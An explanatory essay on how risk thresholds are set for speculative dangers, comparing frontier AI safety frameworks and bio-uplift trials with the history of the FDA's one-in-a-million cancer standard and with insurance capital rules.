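# Who decides when a speculative AI risk must be taken seriously

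## What a risk threshold consists of

Safety rules usually contain a threshold, a point past which somebody has to act. In US aviation, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have been writing thresholds for "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They worry that such models could help terrorists obtain biological weapons, help criminals attack critical infrastructure, or escape human control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to defining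 the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable.

Aviation regulators have decades of crash records to work from, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Most arguments about AI thresholds start from this lack of data.

### What makes a risk speculative

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor sort risk estimates by whether they rest on past cases, theory or judgement alone. Past cases are the most familiar basis; insurers can price a driver's risk of a crash because many similar drivers have crashed before. When a catastrophe has never happened, a good theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers know of thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can work out how often a huge one should occur from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Narayanan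 and Kapoor argue that estimates of human extinction through AI rest on judgement alone, because nothing in the past resembles such an event closely enough to count and no accepted model describes how it would happen.

A speculative risk has no past cases to count, a disputed causal path, and estimates that rest on judgement. It may still be real and large, but the estimates do little to settle whether it is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 250 times the figure that a group of "skeptics" gave. Some risks are more speculative than others. Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to keep statistics on them, so an estimate of AI-assisted hacking can draw on data that an estimate of runaway AI lacks.

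Other dangerous industries more or less waited for evidence, improving their safety rules as accidents happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why this might fail for AI. The plainest is that some harms could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but they question the legitimacy of acting without it. In their view, a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and a guess expressed as a probability is a poor one. Both points seem right, which is why it is so hard to agree on a threshold for a speculative risk.

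### Five choices behind one number

Setting a threshold takes five decisions: what to measure, where to put the number, what standard of evidence to apply, who judges whether the evidence meets it, and who may change the rule.

In US aviation, the measure is the probability of a failure that would bring the aircraft down, and the limit is one in a billion per flight-hour. The manufacturer must show, by analysis and testing, that a design meets this limit. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, judges the evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the agency also sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving it to airlines or manufacturers.

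In AI, a single company often makes all five decisions in its safety framework, a published policy stating which model abilities trigger which safeguards. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, many of the measures in them were voluntary, and the companies lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk. As a result, outsiders often have to infer a company's risk thresholds from its actions, such as delaying a release or restricting access.

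### Compute, capability, risk and harm

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training a model, above which legal duties apply. It is counted in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer can forecast the figure before training starts and report it without judging how dangerous the model is. But compute is a very indirect measure of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms all make a model more capable without increasing its compute, so a model below the threshold may come to do what once took a model above it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the measure only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.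 They say regulators should not use it alone to decide what safeguards those models need.

A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers safeguards. One example, from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can more or less test for this, and most safety frameworks rest on thresholds of this kind. The tests don't cover the rest of the causal chain, including how many people want to build such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared their targets are. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting these thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to disaster, not how likely that is. Some harms, such as the risks to fundamental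 rights that Ziosi and colleagues mention, hardly show up in tests of ability.

A risk threshold, in the strict sense, is a stated probability of a given harm above which someone must act. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack in the coming year by more than one percentage point. Such a threshold directly limits what people care about, the risk of harm. A company can also apply the same limit to different dangers, so that it does not spend heavily on reducing one while tolerating far more risk from another. And because the limit is set before the risk is estimated, nobody can see an unwelcome estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

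The weakness of a risk threshold is that it depends on a risk estimate, and there is little incident data on frontier AI to base one on. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk into stages and giving each to a different assessor, so that no single assessor could steer the total. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on through to the release.

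Overall, they advise using the two kinds of threshold together. A company first decides how much risk is too much, then models how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, and finally estimates the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for day-to-day decisions.

A harm threshold is the amount of damage at which an outcome counts as catastrophic under a law or policy. The UK's National Risk Register sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites these figures alongside the "tens of billions of dollars" common among developers. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 1,500 people with an AI model's help would exceed the UK threshold. Such a threshold is easy to understand,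 and after a disaster anyone can check whether it was crossed, at least once the cause of the deaths is clear. Before a disaster, it is incomplete because it specifies a severity but no probability, and almost any powerful technology could conceivably kill 1,000 people.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Whatever measure a threshold uses, someone has to decide whether to apply it to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what already exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because researchers can compare people who have a model with people who don't, even when nobody knows the underlying probability of a catastrophe.

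The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Williams and colleagues describe several in use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack was 1% before modern AI, existing models have raised it to 1.5%, and a new model would raise it to 1.6%. The increase would be 0.6 percentage points over the world before modern AI, but 0.1 over the world today. A company that had promised to act on an increase of 0.5 points would have to act under the first baseline but not the second. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found them inconsistent about which of these two baselines they were using.

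Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk as differences, never only as ratios, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The burden of proof

In practice, the standard of evidence for a risk threshold can matter more than the number, though people argue mostly about where to set the number. A recent experiment is a good test case because its result was so unclear.

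In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a biology laboratory. The participants worked without instruction on tasks that modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, but half had AI tools blocked. The other half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

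It's hard to tell whether the models helped. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for, and they estimated that a trial with such low success rates had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

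Suppose a company has promised stricter safeguards for any model that doubles a novice's success rate. The trial neither showed nor ruled out a doubling, so the company would do nothing under the rule "act if danger is shown" but would have to bring in the safeguards under the rule "act unless safety is shown". The two rules would still lead to opposite decisions if the threshold were set at a 1.2-fold or 2.5-fold improvement, because both figures lie inside the interval.

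The rules also give developers different incentives. A small, noisy test seldom shows danger, so it helps the developer if danger is what has to be shown. If the developer has to show safety instead, the same test counts against it, which gives it a reason to run a bigger one. But no trial, however large, can bring the upper end of an interval down to zero effect, so a rule that requires proof of safety still needs a number for how safe is safe enough. Otherwise it would forbid everything. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic leaned towards caution in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

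A different test might have settled the disagreement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on novices who answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, and their odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If the company's threshold were a doubling of those odds, both rules would call for action, because the whole interval is above two. But answering questions about viruses is different from growing one, and deciding which test better reflects the danger takes judgement. The laboratory trial also does not establish the risk from later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst-case estimate.

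An example from Lohn shows how the two rules differ. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief, Lohn's term for how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll, is 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star. Plausibility, his term for how far the evidence leaves a star possible, is 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank. Someone pressed for a single probability might say 1/3, based on the faces already seen. The rule "act if danger is shown" compares Belief with the threshold, and "act unless safety is shown" compares Plausibility with it. If a star represents danger and the threshold is one half, the die is safe under the first rule and dangerous under the second.

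With AI, most of the possibilities are unknown. Lohn notes that an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have evidence that gives 25% support to catastrophe and 75% to safety. An expert with almost no evidence could give the same estimate, with 0.1% support for catastrophe, 0.3% for safety and the rest unknown. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

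### Comparing probabilities

Risk figures come in different units, and confusing them can easily produce a hundredfold error. If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small risks this is close to *n* times *p*.

| Chance per year | Chance over an 80-year lifetime | Chance over a century |
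|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 63% |

A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century is about 1 in 950 per year if the risk stays level, which hardly anyone expects for AI. Toxicology's one-in-a-million standard covers a lifetime of exposure. Many other safety regulators apply the same figure to a single year, which allows about eighty times as much risk over eighty years. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on a catastrophic failure applies to each flight hour. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year at exactly that limit would expect one such failure every ten years.

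The number of hazards a limit covers also matters. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed is about the same, although the number is about three times higher. AI has no settled convention for which hazards a limit should cover together or over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months as a convenient period, but point out that a biological weapon might take several years to develop and so fall outside it.

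A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between a risk that people face separately and a risk that everyone dies at once. If each of eight billion people independently runs a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, about 8,000 die every year. If instead there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies together, each person's risk is the same and the expected number of deaths is still 8,000 a year, but almost every year passes without a death until the event happens and kills everyone.

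Regulators therefore often set separate "societal" limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and they agree much less on these. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though both countries are rich and careful and people understand this kind of accident fairly well. Extinction also raises the question of how much to count the people who would otherwise have lived later, which can't be answered by converting units.

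Toxicologists, insurers, physicists, forecasters, the EU, US legislatures, Anthropic and OpenAI have all had to make some version of these choices, with very different amounts of evidence. For each of them, one can ask what the threshold measures and in what unit, who chose the number, and on what grounds. Must somebody act when the evidence is ambiguous, or may they wait? Who decides whether a chemical, an experiment or a model has crossed the threshold, and what does that person stand to lose by saying yes? Has anyone since changed the threshold, or avoided changing it by changing the test or the baseline instead?

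## Toxicology: how one in a million came to mean negligible

Toxicologists faced a version of this problem around 1960. They knew that certain chemicals gave laboratory animals cancer at high doses, but they did not know whether traces of those chemicals in food harmed anyone, and they could not find out with any experiment of practical size. The US government first banned such chemicals from food. Its regulators later decided to treat a residue as harmless if it posed a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. This became the best-known example of a de minimis risk, one too small to warrant action.

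### A ban that depended on the test

In 1958 Congress barred companies from putting an additive in food unless they had first shown it to be safe. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, an additive that caused cancer in people or animals could not count as safe at any dose. The argument for the clause was that nobody could yet tell how much or how little of a carcinogen it takes to cause cancer in a human being. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019), a memoir by a former scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the health secretary of the time gave Congress a statement to this effect from the National Cancer Institute.

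Four years later Congress made an exception for drugs and additives fed to livestock. Farmers were using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to make animals grow faster, and most of it passed out of the body before slaughter. The exception, known as the "DES proviso", let them use a carcinogenic drug as long as an FDA-approved test found no residue of it in the meat. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts that Representative Leonor Sullivan objected, warning that new tests would keep revealing residues that the old ones had missed. The government had recently spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market after finding residues in birds it had thought safe. An amendment to remove the exception failed.

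Sullivan was right about the tests. Merrill notes in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978) that chemists in 1958 could detect amounts down to about 50 parts per million. By the late 1970s they were detecting parts per trillion. "No residue" had become a much stricter requirement, although Congress had not changed the wording.

Rodricks ran into the same difficulty with aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that mould produces on peanuts and other crops. The FDA had set its limit at roughly the lowest level that chemists could measure, first 30 and then 20 micrograms per kilogram. By 1972 they could measure 2, and lowering the limit to match would have condemned a large part of the peanut crop. The approach could also lead the FDA to allow more of a strong carcinogen than of a weak one, if the strong one was harder to detect. In 1974 Rodricks wrote a three-page memo pointing out that a detection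 limit does not measure safety. The head of the FDA's toxicology division, who had been thinking along the same lines, replied with a folder of papers to read.

### How safe is safe?

The most useful paper in the folder, by two scientists at the National Cancer Institute, grew out of a panic over cranberries. Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, the health secretary advised Americans not to buy cranberries because inspectors had found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in some of them. The department then asked the institute how to tell which carcinogens were safe and at what doses, according to Kelly's (1991) history, *The Myth of 10<sup>-6</sup> as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*. Kelly is a toxicology consultant who thinks the one-in-a-million standard has wasted billions of dollars.

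Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, began by giving up on absolute safety, because no experiment can demonstrate it. Suppose 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour. If the true risk were 4.5%, this would still happen one time in a hundred, so the experiment shows only that the risk is below 4.5%, at 99% confidence. Testing 1,000 mice and finding no tumours lowers the limit to 0.46%. Showing directly that a risk is below 1 in 100 million would take some 460 million mice without a single tumour. Mantel and Bryan added that insisting on absolute safety could backfire, since in practice people would accept 100 tumour-free mice as proof of it.

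They proposed instead to name a tiny risk that would count as "virtual safety" and then calculate the dose at which the risk would be that small. They chose a risk of 1 in 100 million, but called the figure arbitrary and said that others might serve as well. When Kelly later asked how they had arrived at it, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The calculation extends a curve far beyond the data. Mantel and Bryan assumed that as the dose falls, the risk shrinks along the tail of a bell curve, moving one standard deviation further out with each tenfold cut in dose. A risk of 4.5% is 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in 100 million is 5.612 below. The difference is 3.917, so the dose must fall by a factor of 10<sup>3.917</sup>, or about 8,300. If 100 mice stayed free of tumours at some dose, the virtually safe dose is 1/8,300 of it.

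Nobody could check that the curve had this shape at such low doses. Mantel and Bryan tried to err on the safe side by assuming that risk falls more slowly with dose than experiments usually show. For a tenfold cut in dose, they assumed a shift of one standard deviation, while the death rate from most poisons shifts by ten or more.

Their method rewarded good evidence. A company that tested ten animals and saw no tumours would get a safe dose of 1/190,000 of the dose tested, while one that tested a thousand and saw none would get 1/1,000. Under the Delaney Clause, by contrast, a company gained nothing from a more sensitive experiment and could lose the product. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* argues more generally that treating a chemical much more strictly once the evidence against it is clear may discourage careful testing.

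### How the FDA picked the number

The FDA needed a rule for approving tests under the DES proviso. The need had become urgent after doctors in the early 1970s traced vaginal cancers in young women to DES their mothers had taken during pregnancy. In July 1973 the agency proposed that a test should be sensitive enough to detect any residue above the virtually safe dose. It adopted Mantel and Bryan's method and their figure of 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". The quotation comes from *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an anonymous set of research notes that quotes the FDA's notices at length.

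The final rule, in February 1977, raised the acceptable lifetime risk a hundredfold, from the 1 in 100 million that two statisticians had assumed for the sake of a calculation to 1 in a million. According to Rodricks, the idea came from the FDA's general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, after long discussions with the agency's scientists. Hutt also shortened "virtually safe dose" to "safe dose", saying that the FDA did not permit doses of added carcinogens that were only virtually safe. He had left the post by the time the agency adopted the rule. Rodricks, who supported the change, says the choice of risk level was a matter of policy, not science.

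The FDA gave its reasons most fully in 1979, when it proposed the rule again. The same notes quote the agency as having found 1 in 100 million "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress had meant to allow. Outsiders had suggested levels from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency admitted that it had difficulty choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and said that it had taken the more cautious figure to protect health.

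This candid account shows how little the stated criteria settled. If 1 in 10,000 was a serious candidate, the requirement not to increase cancer "significantly" left at least a hundredfold range of risk levels open. The FDA chose the lowest level in that range, even though the second criterion favored the highest.

To show how small the risk was, the 1977 notice compared it with the chance of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000 a year. But the one-in-a-million limit on residue risk covers a lifetime. The agency understated its case, because over 70 years the risk of dying in a motor accident comes to about 1.7%, which is some 17,000 times the residue risk rather than 250 times.

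### What the number counts

A risk of one in a million in this sense is the output of a model, and the choice of model can matter more than the choice of risk level. By the late 1970s scientists had shown that Mantel and Bryan's curve could understate the risk at low doses. Regulators turned to linear extrapolation, which makes the simpler assumption that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Under that assumption, if the risk at the tested dose is at most 4.5%, the risk at 1/45,000 of that dose is at most one in a million.

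Applied to Mantel and Bryan's example of 100 mice without tumours, the two methods give these safe doses, as fractions of the dose tested:

| Method | Acceptable risk of 1 in 100 million | Acceptable risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | 1/8,300 | about 1/1,100 |
| Straight line | 1/4,500,000 | 1/45,000 |

When the FDA made the acceptable risk a hundred times higher in 1977, the safe dose in this example rose only about sevenfold. Replacing the curve with a straight line then cut it by a factor of about 40. That left the safe dose at less than a fifth of what it had been under the 1973 proposal, although someone comparing only the two risk levels would think the agency had become far more lenient.

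It isn't entirely clear when the FDA switched to the linear model. Rodricks remembers Hutt's proposal as using a straight line from the start, but the 1977 rule, as quoted in the research notes, used Mantel and Bryan's calculation. Rodricks also recalls assuring colleagues at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), some time after the rule came out, that the FDA had chosen the linear model. The choice was so contentious because several models fitted the animal data equally well but gave widely different estimates of risk at low doses, and more data of the same kind could not show which was right.

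The result also applies to mice or rats rather than people. Mantel and Bryan advised researchers to start as if they were trying to protect the animals, then use judgement to extrapolate to humans. When the FDA explained its rule, it described a maximum lifetime risk "to the test animal on the order of 1 in 1 million", and treated a residue at that level as an insignificant risk to consumers.

If the figure does hold for people, and all 340 million Americans ate a residue at exactly the permitted level throughout their lives, a one-in-a-million risk would mean 340 cases of cancer, or about 5 a year over 70 years. This is the model's upper bound. Most people would eat less than the permitted amount, and the true number could be zero. Counting cases could not reveal it, because about one in three Americans develops cancer anyway, and 340 extra cases would be undetectable among more than 110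 million. Regulators therefore cannot use cancer records to test whether a limit this low is wrong, whereas aviation regulators can compare their limit with crash records.

The reliability of this upper bound is disputed. Perera and Boffetta (1988) object that the standard linear model treats everyone as equally susceptible and assumes that chemicals do not interact with one another or with other causes of cancer. People's bodies differ considerably in how they process carcinogens, so the upper bound may be too low for some people.

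The same argument arose over seafood after the BP oil spill of 2010. The FDA had calculated how much oil-derived contamination people could safely eat. Dickey (2012), in *FDA Risk Assessment of Seafood Contamination after the BP Oil Spill*, defended the agency's approach by arguing that such assessments deliberately err on the side of safety. Rotkin-Ellman and Solomon, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, replied that the choice of assumptions could change the conclusion. Their own assessment, designed to protect vulnerable groups, differed from the FDA's by a factor of up to 10,000, far more than the hundredfold change of 1977.

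### From cattle drugs to waste sites

Other agencies soon adopted the number. The EPA had to deal with carcinogens in air, water and soil, where a complete ban was impossible, and by the late 1970s it was moving faster than the FDA. Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, writes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that each use of risk assessment made the agency more familiar with the technique and more confident in relying on it.

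In 1991 Kelly tried to find out where the one-in-a-million figure came from. She called the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others, but found no official at any agency using the figure who knew its basis. One federal employee told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Some people guessed that the figure came from pesticide law, or from the chance of being struck by lightning.

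Kelly's main criticism is that one in a million changed meaning as it spread. The FDA had called it "essentially zero", a level below which it would not look further, and had said that this was not a definition of acceptable risk. But officials cleaning up toxic waste sites came to treat it as the highest risk they could accept. Kelly compares this to police who ignore any car moving at less than one mile an hour because it is practically parked, and then find that one mile an hour has become the speed limit.

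The comparison fits the FDA's wording but is too harsh on the waste rules. Kelly herself reports that the 1990 federal plan for waste sites accepted risks from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with the lower figure as a "point of departure". New Jersey's policy for waste incinerators was similar. Officials called a risk below 1 in a million negligible and one above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and judged cases in between on their merits. With two thresholds, officials can still use the smaller number for its original purpose, deciding when to stop looking.

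Agencies did not follow a single figure in practice. Travis and colleagues (1987) reviewed federal standards and abandoned proposals to see what level of cancer risk had led agencies to regulate, and reported a surprising degree of consistency. Kelly, who counts 132 decisions in the review, interprets the result as showing that agencies accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than one in a million. But she also found EPA rules for arsenic whose target risks differed by a factor of a million. She thinks public fear explains much of the variation, since waste sites frighten people more than car exhaust does.

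### What the courts allowed

As the agencies grew used to tolerating small risks, judges decided whether the law allowed it. Their decisions depended on the wording of each statute.

In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a benzene standard set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, and OSHA had a policy of reducing carcinogens in the workplace as far as technology allowed, without first asking whether the amounts present were dangerous. The opinion said that "safe" does not mean "risk free". *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains that OSHA could regulate only after finding that benzene posed a "significant risk", and that agencies took this as a strong signal to estimate risks in numbers before acting.

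The Benzene case put the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas food law required the company to show that an additive was safe. A chemical with very little evidence either way could therefore be allowed in factory air but kept out of food.

In the 1980s the FDA tried to read an exception for insignificant risks into the Delaney Clause. It wanted to approve colour additives that caused cancer in animals but posed only a trivial risk to people, and argued that these additives did not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the law. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges accepted that the FDA had some discretion in deciding whether a substance causes cancer in animals, but held that it could not start from the small human risk and "work back" to a finding that the substance was not a carcinogen. Once the agency found that an additive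 causes cancer in animals, the ban was automatic. Another appeals court applied the same reasoning to the EPA and pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that Congress had meant to ban all carcinogenic additives "regardless of amount or significance of risk".

Both courts ruled that Congress had set the threshold at zero and that an agency could not change it, even if the agency thought it foolish. Neither court said the risks were large.

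The FDA's rule on animal drugs survived longer, because the DES proviso gave the agency power to approve tests. But in 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel found a legal flaw in it that echoed Sullivan's worry of 1962. The FDA could use the one-in-a-million level to decide how sensitive a test had to be, and could reject a drug if no test was sensitive enough. But it could not call meat free of residue if an approved test had found any. The FDA later deleted its definition for this reason, in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*.

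In 1996 Congress replaced the ban on carcinogenic pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". Walker (2001), in *Some Dangers of Taking Precautions Without Adopting the Precautionary Principle*, points out that this wording contains no number, but that the accompanying House report made clear Congress expected a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million, calculated on cautious assumptions. The EPA could allow a higher risk where farmers needed a pesticide to avoid a serious disruption of the food supply. The Delaney Clauses stayed in force for food additives, colourings and animal drugs. Walker thinks the benefits of pesticides clearly influenced Congress's decision to treat them more leniently, but argues that the weaker standard still needs a justification, which the benefits of particular pesticides might supply.

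### Substances nobody has tested

The Delaney Clause applies only once somebody has found that a substance causes cancer. Thousands of chemicals in packaging and kitchen equipment can seep into food in tiny amounts, and nobody has tested most of them. Under the FDA's "threshold of regulation", a company may ask the agency to exempt such a chemical from the usual approval process if it would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of what people eat and drink. That is 1.5 micrograms a day for someone who consumes three kilograms of food and drink daily.

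The FDA chose this level by examining the potency of chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. At 0.5 parts per billion, most of them would pose a risk of around one in a million or less. So even if an untested chemical turned out to cause cancer, the risk at that level would probably be negligible. This reasoning uses evidence about a class of chemicals in place of evidence about the particular one, so it works only if the untested chemicals resemble the tested ones. Known carcinogens do not qualify for the exemption.

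Meat inspectors use a similar threshold. WATTAgNet's *Approach to residues without established public health tolerances being standardized* describes how the US Food Safety and Inspection Service works out a "de minimis level" for industrial chemicals, heavy metals and other contaminants that have no official limit but keep turning up in meat as tests improve.

The threshold of regulation is sensible on its own, but combined with the Delaney Clause it can leave a company worse off for testing a chemical. A packaging chemical that nobody has tested may reach the public at 0.5 parts per billion. If a company tests it thoroughly and finds tumours in rats, the chemical loses the exemption, even if the tests also show that the risk at that level is far below one in a million.

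### For and against ignoring small risks

The practical case for a de minimis rule is strong. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes agencies with a legal duty to regulate whole classes of substances and too few staff to study them one by one. Chemists kept finding more carcinogens at lower concentrations, many of them natural components of ordinary food. A cut-off lets an agency focus on the worst hazards and gives companies a target they can plan for. It also relieves some of the pressure on scientists to judge tiny risks they know almost nothing about. Many of the risks it excludes would never have been regulated anyway. Extreme caution also harms people if it reduces their exposure to an uncertain danger by increasing their exposure to a known one.

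Yet a limit on each substance does not limit the total. A person exposed to a hundred carcinogens, each at exactly one in a million, runs a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000. If every American were exposed this way, the 340 cases would become 34,000, and more if some of the chemicals strengthen one another's effects, as Perera and Boffetta suspect. A company or an agency can also make a risk look negligible by dividing it into small enough parts. Philosophers have raised this objection to de minimis rules in general.

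The size of the population also matters. Whipple (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, notes that radiation specialists had long distinguished risks to individuals from risks to populations. A waste site that gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer will probably harm nobody, since the expected number of cases is 0.1. A food residue that gives each of 340 million people a one in a million chance could cause 340 cases. Under a threshold for individual risk, the waste site is unacceptable and the residue is negligible. The justification is fairness rather than saving the most lives, since each neighbour has a claim not to bear a hundred times the risk that others bear.

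Cut-offs also raise the question of consent. According to Kelly, the general view is that only the people exposed to a hazard, or health officials acting for them, can properly decide whether its risk is acceptable. A cut-off that an agency applies to everyone in advance leaves them little chance to do so. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* adds that such a rule may seem to officially approve risks that regulators had only tolerated, and that people react to the kind of risk as much as to its size. Uncertain risks of cancer are among those they mind most.

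People mind a risk less when they can see what they get in return. On March 9, 1977, fifteen days after the one-in-a-million rule appeared, the FDA announced a plan to ban saccharin, then a hugely popular sweetener, under the Delaney Clause because rats fed enormous amounts of it had developed bladder cancer. Merrill begins his study of food law with this announcement. The public objected, and Congress passed a law to keep saccharin on sale. The one-in-a-million figure caused no such outcry. Many people had written to the FDA to complain that the earlier limit of 1 in 100 million was too strict, but when the agency asked for views on one in a million, it received two comments, by Kelly's count.

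## Insurance: which remote losses are priced, capped or excluded

The FDA used its one-in-a-million level to decide which risks the public could ignore. An insurer considering a remote loss has the narrower concern of whether it can price the loss and stay solvent after paying for it. Insurers readily cover driving, which kills people every day, because the number of claims hardly changes from year to year, but they may refuse a much safer activity if one accident could ruin them.

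Kunreuther points out in *Decision Making for Low Probability Events* that an event with a low probability for one party may have a high probability for another. Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. A fire is unlikely for the owner, but a company that insures a million such houses can expect about 1,000 fires a year, and if the houses burn independently, the total will almost always be within 10% of that. If instead an earthquake has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying all million houses at once, the average annual cost is the same, but the earthquake would probably bankrupt the company.

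### Capital for a 1-in-200 year

Insurers hold capital to cover losses beyond the expected ones that premiums pay for. *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which set out the EU's Solvency II rules, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover a one-year loss that it has only a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding. This loss is the "value-at-risk" of the insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5%.

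A 1-in-200 annual loss is less remote than it sounds. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or 9.5%. Such losses are also common across a whole industry. The EU had roughly 4,500 insurers when officials were designing the rule, and if each had held only the minimum capital, about 23 would have run out of it in an average year.

The European Commission proposed the figure in 2005 as a working hypothesis and kept it after trial runs with insurers. It corresponds roughly to a BBB credit rating, which agencies give to companies with good but not strong finances. A stricter figure would have protected policyholders better but made European insurers less competitive. Banks must meet a 1-in-1,000 standard for losses on their loans, and the usual justification is that a failing bank can endanger the financial system. So capital rules do take outsiders into account,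 but mainly as people a company's failure might hurt. They don't address whether the company should insure the activity at all.

They also take no account of how bad the worst years are. Two insurers that each have a 0.4% chance of losing more than their capital both comply, even if one would fall short by €1 million and the other by €10 billion. The Commission considered a measure that averages the losses beyond the cut-off. It judged this better in theory but harder to calculate and more prone to error, and left it as an option for insurers that build their own models. The directive requires capital only for "quantifiable" risks, so a danger that nobody can quantify may not increase the capital required.

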